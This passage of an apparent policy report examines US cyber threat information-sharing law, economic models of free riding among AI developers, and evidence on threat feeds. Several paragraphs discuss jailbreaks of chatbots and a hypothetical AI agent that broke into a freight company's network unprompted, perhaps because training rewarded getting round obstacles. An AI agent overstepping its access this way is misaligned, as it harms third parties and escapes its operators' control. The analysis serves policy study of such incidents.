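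To be protected, a company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The bank may share the domain and the fingerprint, but it should delete the clerk's name. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent reviews by inspectors general have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the Act does not require anyone to share information or to act on what they receive. A bank that ignores the alert has therefore not broken this law, although its customers may have other grounds for complaint.

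Federal agencies, too, must have procedures for sharing what they know, including classified indicators for recipients with security clearances. The text on govinfo, the official publishing site, requires those procedures to use existing bodies, including sector ISACs, as much as possible. Agencies must also have a way to notify recipients when an indicator turns out to be wrong, which would have helped the banks if the domain had belonged to the payroll service.

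### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress originally set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025, the same day MS-ISAC's federal agreement ended. It has since extended the Act three times, twice after letting it lapse. The protections were not in force from 1 October to 12 November 2025 or from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), an article on a small news site. The February extension lasted until 30 September 2026. Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports. Congress had not passed a longer renewal by 23 November.

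Companies can keep sharing during a lapse, but the Act doesn't protect what they newly share. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) notes that the first lapse left companies unsure about taking part in ISACs. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that the February law applied retroactively from the original expiry date, so companies that had kept sharing were protected in the end. But they could not have known in October that this would happen.

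It is less clear how much sharing stopped. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who estimated that expiry might cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%, but the little evidence since then suggests a smaller effect. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* describes the real impact of the first lapse as apparently limited. According to Bureaucracy Times, Michael Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security companies, and co-wrote the CNAS article.

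These are impressions rather than measurements, and both lapses were short. Companies with existing contracts and working relationships could wait for Congress to act. A permanent expiry might be quite different, particularly for new ventures. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes a July letter in which industry associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and fixing flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act. The associations were lobbying for an extension, so they had reason to describe the risk strongly.

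Most of the resistance to renewal concerns issues other than threat indicators. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Other senators have proposed a plain ten-year extension. The House included a renewal through 2035 in its annual defence bill, but a Senate vote on 14 July to begin debating the Senate's own defence bill failed, 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, calls the defence bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

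An older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, has no expiry date. It protects some information that companies voluntarily give DHS from public disclosure and from use in civil lawsuits. But it would not protect a warning that one bank sent directly to another.

### Conversations that contain no indicators

Suppose banks, power companies and telecom operators want to work out which of them would fail first if an attack disabled a large cloud provider. Each would have to describe its weaknesses to the others and to government officials, and very little of this would fit into a STIX record. From 2006 they could hold such discussions in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS had exempted from the law requiring federal advisory committees to meet in public. DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025.

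CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came 15 months later. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, CIPAC gave participants liability protections so that executives could discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The DHS filing that set up ANCHOR-CI omits these protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had counted on them to discuss vulnerabilities candidly.

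Health-ISAC naturally favours stronger protection for its members. Even making the 2015 Act permanent might not fill the gap, because the Act protects indicators and defensive measures, and a frank discussion of strategy may contain neither. AI developers and infrastructure operators would often need such discussions. For example, a hospital network might want to ask a developer how to prepare for models that find flaws faster than its hospitals can fix them, but it would have to admit how slowly they fix flaws now.

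### Which AI information would the Act cover?

The 2015 Act does not specifically address AI, and neither does the DHS guidance on it, which the department last updated in November 2025, according to CNAS. Several experts in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, name insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts also told GAO that uncertainty over liability is a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

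The Act does not use the word "AI", but this may not be a serious obstacle, because an AI system is software and the Act's definitions are broad. The text on govinfo defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. A "cyber threat indicator" is information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control or the harm an incident caused. The readings below apply these definitions to three kinds of AI information, and a court could disagree with any of them.

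Whether the Act covers a jailbreak depends on what the safeguard was protecting. A prompt that makes a bank's chatbot reveal other customers' balances compromises confidential information and easily fits the definitions. If a prompt gets a model to write working ransomware, the developer can argue that it is part of a method of attack, especially once somebody has used it in one. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen may be much more alarming, but it endangers people, and the Act defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its information. This jailbreak therefore probably falls outside the Act. The definition of a threat also excludes actions that solely violate consumer terms of service, which describes much everyday jailbreaking.

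Dangerous capabilities are harder to fit under the Act. Suppose that Alder, the invented developer from earlier, finds in testing that its new model can break into well-defended company networks without help. Alder can share the specific flaws the model finds under the Act, because they are vulnerabilities. It is less clear that the Act covers the general finding, because a capability is not an action and nobody has yet tried to use it against anyone. Alder could argue that its rival Birch needs the finding to defend itself. But sharing it may also reveal how good the model is and when Alder plans to release it, which is close to the competitive plans that the antitrust exemption excludes. If the two companies then agreed to delay their releases, neither the Act nor the 2014 statement would give them much reassurance.

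Evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has even less to do with information systems. When Brundage and colleagues raised the idea of an ISAC for AI in 2018, they mainly had in mind sharing information about capabilities, which existing law protects least.

An agent's unprompted intrusion fits the Act's definitions much better, at least when it involves a break-in. Alder's agent reached the freight company through a leaking package server. The definition of a threat does not mention a human attacker, though "unauthorised effort" could imply a person who intends the harm, and it is hard to be sure how a court would read it. But the leak is a vulnerability whoever or whatever exploits it. Alder's test for the leak would also count as a defensive measure, which Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 6* defines as a technique or other measure that "detects, prevents,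 or mitigates" a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The Act therefore probably protects Alder's warning to Birch.

The Act may not protect an explanation of why the agent did it. If Alder suspects that its training rewarded the agent for getting round obstacles, Birch would want to know, but a lawyer would have to argue that this information was necessary to describe the threat. Handing over the agent's complete logs would be riskier. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) makes a comparable point about network sensors, saying that placing them may serve a cybersecurity purpose in a broad sense, but that large-scale government collection of everything passing through a private network is unlikely to meet all of the Act's requirements. And if an agent made a payment nobody wanted, using access it legitimately had, there might be no threat to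 an information system at all.

### Who may receive it

Suppose Alder also wants to tell CAISI, the US AI safety institute, about the intrusion. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which the Act lists among the "appropriate Federal entities". But the protection against lawsuits generally applies only when a company shares information through DHS's channel, with exceptions for follow-up messages and messages to the company's own regulator. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) deals separately with companies that contact federal agencies by other means. If Alder emails CAISI, it may keep the protection against public disclosure but lose the protection against lawsuits.

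This problem could be avoided without a new law. The Act allows the president, after notifying Congress, to designate another department to run a second protected channel. Commerce would be eligible, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would not. Alder could also use the DHS channel and rely on DHS to pass the information to Commerce, though this would be slower.

Sharing abroad is more difficult because the Act's definition of a non-federal entity excludes foreign powers, which include foreign governments and their components. Alder can share indicators with a private company in London under the Act, but apparently not with Britain's AI safety institute. The exclusion does not make it illegal to tell the institute, but Alder would need legal protection from another source, perhaps a contract or British law.

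### Renew the Act or rewrite it?

Congress could renew the Act as it stands or extend it to cover AI. A 2025 article in Lawfare argued for a simple renewal because little time was left and Congress is slow to pass even simple legislation. CNAS wants the Act to cover AI explicitly. One of its proposals would let developers share signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns, with less fear of a lawsuit. In distillation, someone queries a model systematically and trains a competing one on the answers. It is currently unclear whether such queries threaten the security of an information system or merely break a contract.

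Section 1706 of the House defence bill would take a step in this direction. According to MeriTalk, it would add a definition of AI, update the procedures for sharing and address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity. That should settle some doubts, but a definition of AI would not by itself cover the pathogen jailbreak or Alder's finding about its model's capabilities, because the purpose of sharing would still have to be to protect an information system. The federal government's planned AI-ISAC would have the same limits unless Congress widened that purpose or wrote separate protection for AI safety information.

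A wider purpose would let companies share more under an antitrust exemption and immunity from lawsuits, so people who worry about privacy or collusion have a fair reason to object. EconoTimes reported that a White House task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but that the discussion produced no new protection. A task force can recommend a safe harbour, but only Congress can stop shareholders or competitors from suing under federal law.

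## Why would competitors share rather than defend alone?

Legal protection removes some of the reasons not to share, but a company still needs a reason to share, especially with rivals. The usual reason is cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015) reports that policy analysts have suggested sharing information about breaches could be an effective and inexpensive way to improve security. A company that hears about a flaw from someone else doesn't have to find it independently, but it may then stop looking for flaws itself.

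### Five developers and one flaw

Suppose five AI developers, including Alder and Birch, use the same software, which has a flaw. Each developer that searches for the flaw has a 40% chance of finding it, independently of the others. A search costs $1 million, and a developer that neither finds the flaw nor is told about it loses $10 million.

If Alder works alone, it should search, because a search finds the flaw 40% of the time and so cuts its expected loss from 10 to 6. The search itself costs 1, which brings Alder's expected cost to 7. If all five developers search and share what they find, the probability that they all miss the flaw is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Each developer is then safe about 92% of the time, and its expected cost falls from 7 to about 1.8, although none of them spends more on searching.

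But once four others search and share, Alder's own search matters only if all four fail and Alder succeeds. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or about 0.05, which makes the search worth 0.52 to Alder. It costs 1, so Alder stops. The same search is worth 2.6 to the five developers together, so they would all be better off if everyone kept searching. This is a free-rider problem, and it arises because a shared finding is a public good, which one developer can use without leaving less for the others.

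Alder isn't the only one with a reason to stop.

| Others already searching | Chance that one more search finds what they miss | Worth to the searcher | Worth to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 2.6 |

A developer will search if two others do, but not if three do. So three of the five search, two free ride, and the group finds the flaw 78% of the time. Each searcher loses about 3.2 and each free rider 2.2. Even the free riders would do better if everyone searched, but all five do much better than they would alone. In this example, free riding removes about a fifth of the gain from sharing.

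### Overlapping searches and other people's losses

The example assumes the searches are independent. Developers that use the same scanning tools, or hire people with the same training, will tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the five searches succeed or fail together half the time. If all five developers search, they find the flaw 66% of the time instead of 92%. A third search is no longer worth its cost to the searcher, so only two developers search, and they find the flaw 52% of the time. If the searches overlap completely, one search finds everything that five would, so the other four developers are right to stop.

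Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, model overlap between companies' disclosures by assuming that each additional company's disclosure adds less than the one before. Full disclosure may then not be best even for the group, because the last company to disclose can lose more in reputation than the others gain from what it discloses.

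Sharing also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose customers bear 8 of every 10 units of loss and the developer only 2. The first search is then worth just 0.8 to the developer that makes it, which is less than it costs, so nobody searches and there is nothing to share. If the five developers pooled their budgets and acted as one company, they would pay for three searches. Society's total losses are the same as before, so all five searches would still be worthwhile for society. A sharing group can at best get its members to act in their joint interest, so if much of the harm falls on the public, somebody outside the group has to give them a further reason to search.

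### Would a developer that found the flaw tell the others?

So far, we have assumed that firms lose nothing by sharing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that firms may refuse to share even then. In their model, two firms each protect one set of data. A breach costs a firm a fixed amount and doesn't affect the other firm's profits. The model deliberately leaves out the obvious motive for silence, which is that a firm may gain customers when a rival is breached.

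Firm 1 chooses its security spending x₁ to minimise

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

where L₁ is what a breach would cost it and P is the probability of one. The other firm spends x₂ and shares a proportion θ₂ of the benefit, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Firm 1 keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar in expected losses.

Suppose first that an outside body sets the amount of sharing and can enforce it. In the simplest case, a dollar of a partner's shared spending protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own. If two firms would each spend 10 alone and they share half, each now spends 6.67 and gets the equivalent of 3.33 from its partner, so it has the same security for a third less money. In other cases security can improve or get worse. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, the probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the firm saves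 more on security than the extra breaches cost it. Enforced sharing lowers each firm's total cost in every case, but together the firms still spend too little because neither counts the benefit to the other.

Gordon and colleagues model two firms that each choose how much security information to share before deciding how much to spend on security. In the model, neither firm shares anything, because sharing more would give the other a reason to spend less. The other firm would then have less information to offer in return.

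The five developers face the same temptation. If Alder announces that it will keep its findings to itself, and the other four still share with everyone, three of those four will search and Alder is certain to free-ride, at a cost of 2.2. If it promises to share, it may be one of the three searchers, at a cost of 3.2. But if all five reason this way, they will each search alone, at a cost of 7. The argument assumes the others will keep sharing with a company that refuses to reciprocate, which a real group could decline to do.

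### Rivals that gain from sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in the analysis. In their model, two companies with competing products first decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can drive customers away if news of a breach leaks, but it can also attract customers, who have more confidence in a company that they know is learning from its rival's experience.

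If the gain in confidence is large enough compared with the cost of leaks, both companies share some of their information, though never all of it. One company's sharing also encourages the other to share and invest more, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model it encourages the other to spend less. The results differ mainly because Gordon and colleagues count only the savings from shared security, while in the later model better security also increases sales.

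In this model, companies share more when they are larger and, more surprisingly, when their products are closer substitutes. Sharing makes both companies' products more attractive, which reduces the pressure to cut prices, and close rivals benefit most from that. By this reasoning, two developers selling nearly identical AI models to the same banks would have a particularly good reason to share, provided the banks knew about the sharing and cared about it.

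The result reverses if sharing makes customers trust the products less, and neither company then shares anything. An announcement that five chatbots have the same weakness might well have this effect. The incentive also weakens when sharing lowers the rival's cost of each sale, because the rival can then afford to undercut the company that shared. For example, a developer that explains how to run a misuse filter on a tenth of the computing power makes each of its rival's answers cheaper to produce.

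Even when both companies want to share, they share less than an industry body maximising their joint profits would choose. That body would in turn choose less sharing than would be best for society, because it ignores the benefit to customers. The five developers showed the same gap when customers bore most of the loss.

The two models differ on whether sharing attracts or deters further effort, and more theory won't settle which one describes a given industry. Laube and Böhme's (2017) survey of this literature, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, found that empirical validation is often missing and that many theoretical works assume sharing is beneficial.

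### One wall or several

How much free riding matters also depends on how separate efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian compares three ways of defending a city. In the first, everyone works on a single wall whose strength depends on their total effort. In the second, the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, so security depends on the weakest link. In the third, there are several walls and only the highest matters, which Varian calls the best-shot case.

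| | Security depends on | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of everyone's efforts | Several developers search for the same flaw | Those with less to gain for their money leave the work to others |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Members keep a shared warning secret | Nobody benefits from taking more care than the least careful member |
| Best shot | The largest effort | One developer writes a fix that everyone can use | Everyone else waits for that developer |

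The five developers are a total-effort case, except that each can search only once. Varian shows that when the participants are identical, the total effort they choose stays the same however many join, while the best amount for the group rises. Recruiting more members therefore doesn't stop free riding. With ten developers instead of five, three would still search, although eight searches would now be worth paying for.

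Weakest-link problems are different because everyone's security depends on the least careful participant. If participants are identical, they choose the right amount of effort without prompting, because a careless one harms itself as well as the rest. If they differ, the one that gains least from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, and a larger group is likely to include one that gains even less. A warning helps only if that participant can act on it, so lending it an engineer may do more good than sending another alert.

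### Making members contribute

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed rebate equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. Alder would then treat Birch's loss as its own, and under ideal behaviour the charges and rebates would cancel out on average. But the organisation running the scheme would have to verify every loss and know how each company's spending affects its risk. Few developers would disclose that much to a group of rivals. Gordon and colleagues also warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches.

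A membership fee is simpler. Suppose each of the five developers pays 1 to a joint team, which makes five independent searches. Nobody can skip a search, and each developer's expected cost is 1.8. If the team publishes its warnings, Alder can leave, read them for free and lower its expected cost to 1.3. Birch then has a reason to leave too, and the group shrinks to three. If only members receive the warnings, Alder stays, because leaving would mean searching alone at an expected cost of 7. The fee therefore works only if the group excludes those who don't pay, who may include small companies that badly need the warnings. A single team may also use the same method for every search, which would make its searches overlap.

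A group can instead require members to contribute findings in order to receive them. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016), another paper that models sharing as a game, describes two remedies for free riding from earlier work, showing companies what they gain from reciprocity and enforcing sharing by regulation. Either way, someone has to judge whether a company has contributed. An honest search in the example fails 60% of the time, so a developer that reports nothing may have searched as hard as the others. Expelling members after five rounds without a report would remove a developer that never searched, but an honest one would have about an 8% chance of expulsion over the same five rounds. A free rider could also avoid expulsion by submitting something trivial. A legal mandate has a similar weakness, since a company can comply by handing over poor data. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality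 under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023) examines this problem for insurers.

Companies that expect to deal with one another for years have another reason to share. Naghizadeh and Liu treat sharing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by concealing its information, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all disclose than if all conceal. Nobody discloses if the companies interact only once, but over repeated interactions, patient companies can sustain disclosure by making future cooperation depend on past conduct.

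The example suggests this may not take much patience. Suppose the other four can see whether Alder has searched and will stop all sharing if it hasn't. By skipping a search, Alder saves about 0.5 once and then loses 5.2 in every later round. It would cheat only if it valued each round at less than about 8% of the one before.

In practice, companies can't always tell whether the others are sharing honestly. Naghizadeh and Liu consider a monitor, such as a government or a research group, that sometimes suspects an honest company and sometimes misses one that is concealing something. Cooperation can survive these mistakes if the monitor's judgements are informative enough and the companies are sufficiently patient. Companies can also sustain cooperation without a monitor by telling one another whom they suspect. But this shows only that cooperation is possible, and the same companies could settle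 into sharing nothing. Repeated dealings also give companies less reason to cooperate when one round matters more than all the later ones, as it might to a developer that expects its next model to decide the race.

### Leaks and attackers

Gal-Or and Ghose give two examples of what can go wrong after a company shares information. In January 2003 the security company NGSS claimed that CERT/CC had given third parties, including potential competitors, details of flaws that NGSS had reported, and it cut ties with the centre. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT/CC documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list, where attackers could use them.

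A single leak can expose a warning, so secrecy gets harder as a group grows. If each recipient has a 5% chance of leaking a warning, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 19% with four recipients and 64% with twenty. The usual remedy is to share less information. Alder could send Birch a test for the flaw and a way to fix it, without explaining how its own product works or supplying a ready-made attack. This fails when Birch needs the attack itself to check that the fix works, or when there is no fix. Without a fix, Birch can't remove the danger, although it may still be able to watch for attempts to exploit the flaw, and each additional copy of the warning could leak.

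Sharing can also deter attackers, according to work by Schechter and Smith that Gal-Or and Ghose cite. An attack that works on one company is worth less to the attacker if other companies have already heard about it. Whether attackers gain or lose overall probably depends on how quickly recipients can act, which is a reason to send warnings first to those who can fix the problem.

### Blame

A company that admits to a breach may lose customers, partners and some of its stock market value. The standard solution is to report anonymously. The survey *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) describes models in which a trusted third party provides anonymity, much as FS-ISAC does for banks. But anonymity offers less protection in an industry as small as frontier AI.

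Anonymity also makes the other remedies harder to use. Members can't reward Alder for its contributions, or expel it for making none, if they don't know which reports came from Alder. The third party could keep a tally and tell members only who is in good standing. Members would then have to trust it to keep sources confidential, which will be difficult if it shares an office with a regulator.

Some blame is useful, however. When customers bore most of the loss in the example, nobody searched, because the developers lost so little by not searching. Varian shows that, for total-effort problems, a fine can restore the right amount of effort if it equals the other parties' losses and falls on whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply. But a developer that expects a fine for every failure also has a reason to hide its failures.

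For weakest-link problems, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less than a set standard of care. This may suit sharing better, since a developer that met the standard can admit what went wrong without paying for it. The rule fails if nobody can say what reasonable care would have been, which is a real difficulty for incidents of a kind developers have only just begun to see.

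### Collusion

Companies that meet to discuss flaws can also discuss prices. In Gal-Or and Ghose's equations, if a company's sales respond twice as strongly to its own price as to its rival's, collusion raises prices by half and cuts sales by a quarter, for a given level of security. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want the law to let companies coordinate their sharing but forbid them to coordinate prices.

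A narrow agenda helps to keep the two apart, as it does under antitrust law. It works less well when the useful information is itself commercial, such as what a developer's unreleased model can do. It also does not remove the whole effect on prices, because in Gal-Or and Ghose's model sharing eases price competition even if nobody mentions a price. They still find that sharing leaves society better off, since customers get more secure products.

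AI developers might also collude to limit how many searches they pay for. When customers bore most of the loss, the five developers acting together would have paid for only three. Or they might agree to keep quiet about a flaw that embarrassed them all. A rule against discussing prices would not prevent either agreement.

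## Does sharing measurably improve security?

Whether learning about a flaw makes a company safer depends on what the company does next, although in the models of sharing the information alone is enough. In the example of the two banks and the fake invoices, the banks exchanged information when FS-ISAC's alert about the attacker's domain reached the second bank, and the second bank used it when its filter blocked the domain. The alert prevented harm only if a clerk there would otherwise have opened the invoice and nothing else would have stopped the program. Researchers have plenty of data on exchange, some on use and very little on harm.

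### Counting indicators

CISA counts the indicators that pass through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the free federal exchange. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) audits the programme every two years. The figures below come from the office's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
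|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million, stopped sharing. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the 2024 audit attributed the agency's departure to "unspecified security concerns". The same audit found that participants had left partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data.

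The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single source. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the separate collection for federal agencies, or about 4.4 million records in each. The yearly total adds the collections together, so it probably counts most of the platform's records twice. Without the platform's records, the total would have risen from 1.1 million to about 1.5 million.

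Even a real increase in the volume of shared information may be of little use. AIS had its most participants and indicators in 2020, yet DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in 2019 and 2020 on improving the quality of the information. The audit found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

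For the 2025 audit, DHS OIG also asked 135 participants what they thought of AIS, which costs about $1 million a month to run. Only ten answered, all private organisations. Those DHS OIG interviewed called the service useful and effective, but organisations that had found it useless were probably less likely to reply.

### Do more sources mean more information?

Many companies get their indicators from threat feeds, which are lists that security vendors sell or give away. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared the paid feeds of two leading vendors and found almost no overlap between them, or with four large free feeds. Even for the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%, and indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn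 and colleagues, 2019) also found that most of the data in threat feeds is unique to one feed.

The small overlap between the two vendors' lists is encouraging for sharing, because the five developers in the earlier example gained most from pooling their searches when they didn't all find the same things. But it also suggests that each vendor sees very little. If one vendor's list were a random sample of everything a group of attackers used, the proportion of the other vendor's list that it contained would estimate its coverage. Each vendor would then be seeing only a few percent of the group's activity.

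Vendors have different customers in different places, so their feeds overlap less than random samples would, and their real coverage could be much higher than the overlap suggests. Still, a company that subscribes to one feed shouldn't assume that the feed lists most attacks.

A larger group does not necessarily find more new threats. During the pandemic, more than 4,000 people joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community that published a list of malicious domains to block. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found that existing abuse-detection systems had already identified 58.4% of the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19.

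The volunteers therefore added most when they worked on a narrow, new problem. Much of the rest of their list covered kinds of abuse for which other defences already existed. A group of AI developers might also be working on a narrow, new problem for a while, because few established systems look for the failures it would discuss. But Bouwman and colleagues' percentages measure how new the information was, and a domain that nobody else has listed may never have threatened anyone.

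### Speed, accuracy and context

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, examined about 10.4 million records that ten public sources shared between October 2014 and April 2023, all in STIX, the format of FS-ISAC's alert. After removing duplicates, they had about 6.4 million, or roughly 2,000 new records a day. They compared this with the more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs that one testing institute registers daily. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since many of those programs are slightly altered copies of one another.

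The sources' speed depended on what they were sharing. About 72% of malicious web addresses appeared in the shared data no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with many antivirus products. That is fast enough to be useful, although some spam domains last only a day. File fingerprints took much longer to appear. Only two of the sources listed the first known sample of the WannaCry ransomware, 96 and 109 days after VirusTotal first received it. For the Mirai botnet, the delays were 43 and 55 days. A bank that relied on these sources would have received the fingerprint long after the first wave of attacks.

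Accuracy varied just as much. Of the shared web addresses that Jin and colleagues checked, 97% were flagged by at least one of VirusTotal's scanners, compared with only 51% of the IP addresses and 40% of the domains. The scanners may have missed some real threats. In other cases the attacker had probably stopped using the address, and an innocent customer may have taken it over. Expiry dates are meant to deal with this, but only 1.4% of the indicators in the newer version of STIX had one.

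The records also contained little context. More than 90% were simple indicators, and in the older version of STIX only 0.09% of those included a rule for detecting the attack automatically. Of the indicators in the newer version that described how an attack worked, 98% did so only in ordinary prose, which a firewall can't act on. Published reports by security companies contain more explanation, but *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) notes that the long-term picture of who attacks whom remains fragmented for lack of structured data.

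There is also some evidence on whether knowing the source helps. VirusTotal's scanners flagged 99.8% of the web addresses from PhishTank, a named source, and 78% of those with no named producer. PhishTank accounts for nearly all the records with a named source, so the difference may only show that PhishTank's data is reliable.

Jin and colleagues studied only public sources and left out 19 services that were closed or charged a fee. An ISAC whose analysts check each report may do much better than these public sources. Jin and colleagues also did not track whether anyone used the records, so they could not answer the question in their subtitle, "Does it really help?"

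### From warning to action

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, followed information further by planting it themselves. They wrote a harmless program that behaved suspiciously, then uploaded a different copy to each of 30 security vendors. Whenever somebody ran a copy, it contacted a web address unique to that run and left behind a new copy, which worked the same way and carried a record of the earlier runs. The researchers used these addresses to work out which vendors had passed the program on, to whom and how quickly. They then checked whether anyone blocked the addresses' domains or shut them down.

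Two thirds of the vendors analysed the program, and the first analysis almost always happened within half an hour. Only 17% of vendors shared what they had extracted. Four vendors did much of the redistribution, so a delay at one of them, or at a company that supplied them, held up everyone further along. One antivirus company apparently waited about two days before passing its copy on. Such delays increased the time to block or suspend a domain by up to 20%.

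Once the information had spread, somebody usually acted on it. Services that filter domain look-ups often blocked the planted domains within a day, and registrars, the companies that sell domain names, suspended them after 8 to 11 days. This is much better evidence that shared information gets used than a count of indicators. But the researchers registered only nine domains, and the program was harmless, so blocking them prevented no harm. The vendors were also companies with public upload pages and, unlike ISAC members, had not agreed to help one another.

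Some information is never used because the recipient has no time for it. *A different cup of TI?*, the 2020 study of paid feeds, included interviews with 14 security professionals who used them. It reports that poor coverage bothered them less than one might expect, because they mainly wanted to save their analysts' time. CISA officials similarly told DHS OIG that AIS participants could cope with the volume but struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their own sector, and that many commercial security tools did not fully support the latest version of the format.

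CISA has given up sharing classified indicators. It gave 2,315 of them to a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024. It had concluded that they cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that CISA didn't have a firm count of the successes either.

### Does publishing a flaw speed up the fix?

The response to a disclosed flaw is easier to measure, because a patch has a release date. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. They later published a journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*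 (2010).

This supports CERT/CC's view that manufacturers respond to the prospect of publication. But when the blog Shape of Code (2016) replotted the group's data, which cover 2001 to 2003, the simple comparison did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The estimated gain therefore seems to depend on how the researchers adjusted for other differences between the flaws that became public and those that stayed private.

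Arora and colleagues also found that manufacturers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They suggest that CERT/CC's analysis and its contacts with manufacturers may have sped up responses. That is plausible, and it would be evidence that a coordinator is useful, as well as publication. But CERT/CC chooses which cases to accept, and those may have been more urgent in ways that a severity score doesn't measure.

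Publishing a flaw can speed up the patch without reducing harm, because users still have to install the patch and attackers learn about the flaw too. If a manufacturer takes 60 days to fix a flaw that stays private and 31 days to fix one that is published immediately, customers wait about half as long for the second patch, but attackers know about the flaw for all 31 days.

### Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in 2008. *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) cites some estimates that it infected 15 million computers at its peak. Infected machines looked for instructions at a changing list of web domains, so the worm's author could try to control them by registering a domain on the list. About two dozen technology and security companies, together with universities and other institutes, formed the Conficker Working Group to stop this. They worked out which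 domains the worm would try, and the organisations that manage domain names blocked them.

The Department of Homeland Security paid for *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group consultancy's account of the effort. According to a message on the NANOG mailing list for network operators, the consultancy did the research independently and interviewed some of the working group's members, though some press coverage treats the report as the working group's own assessment.

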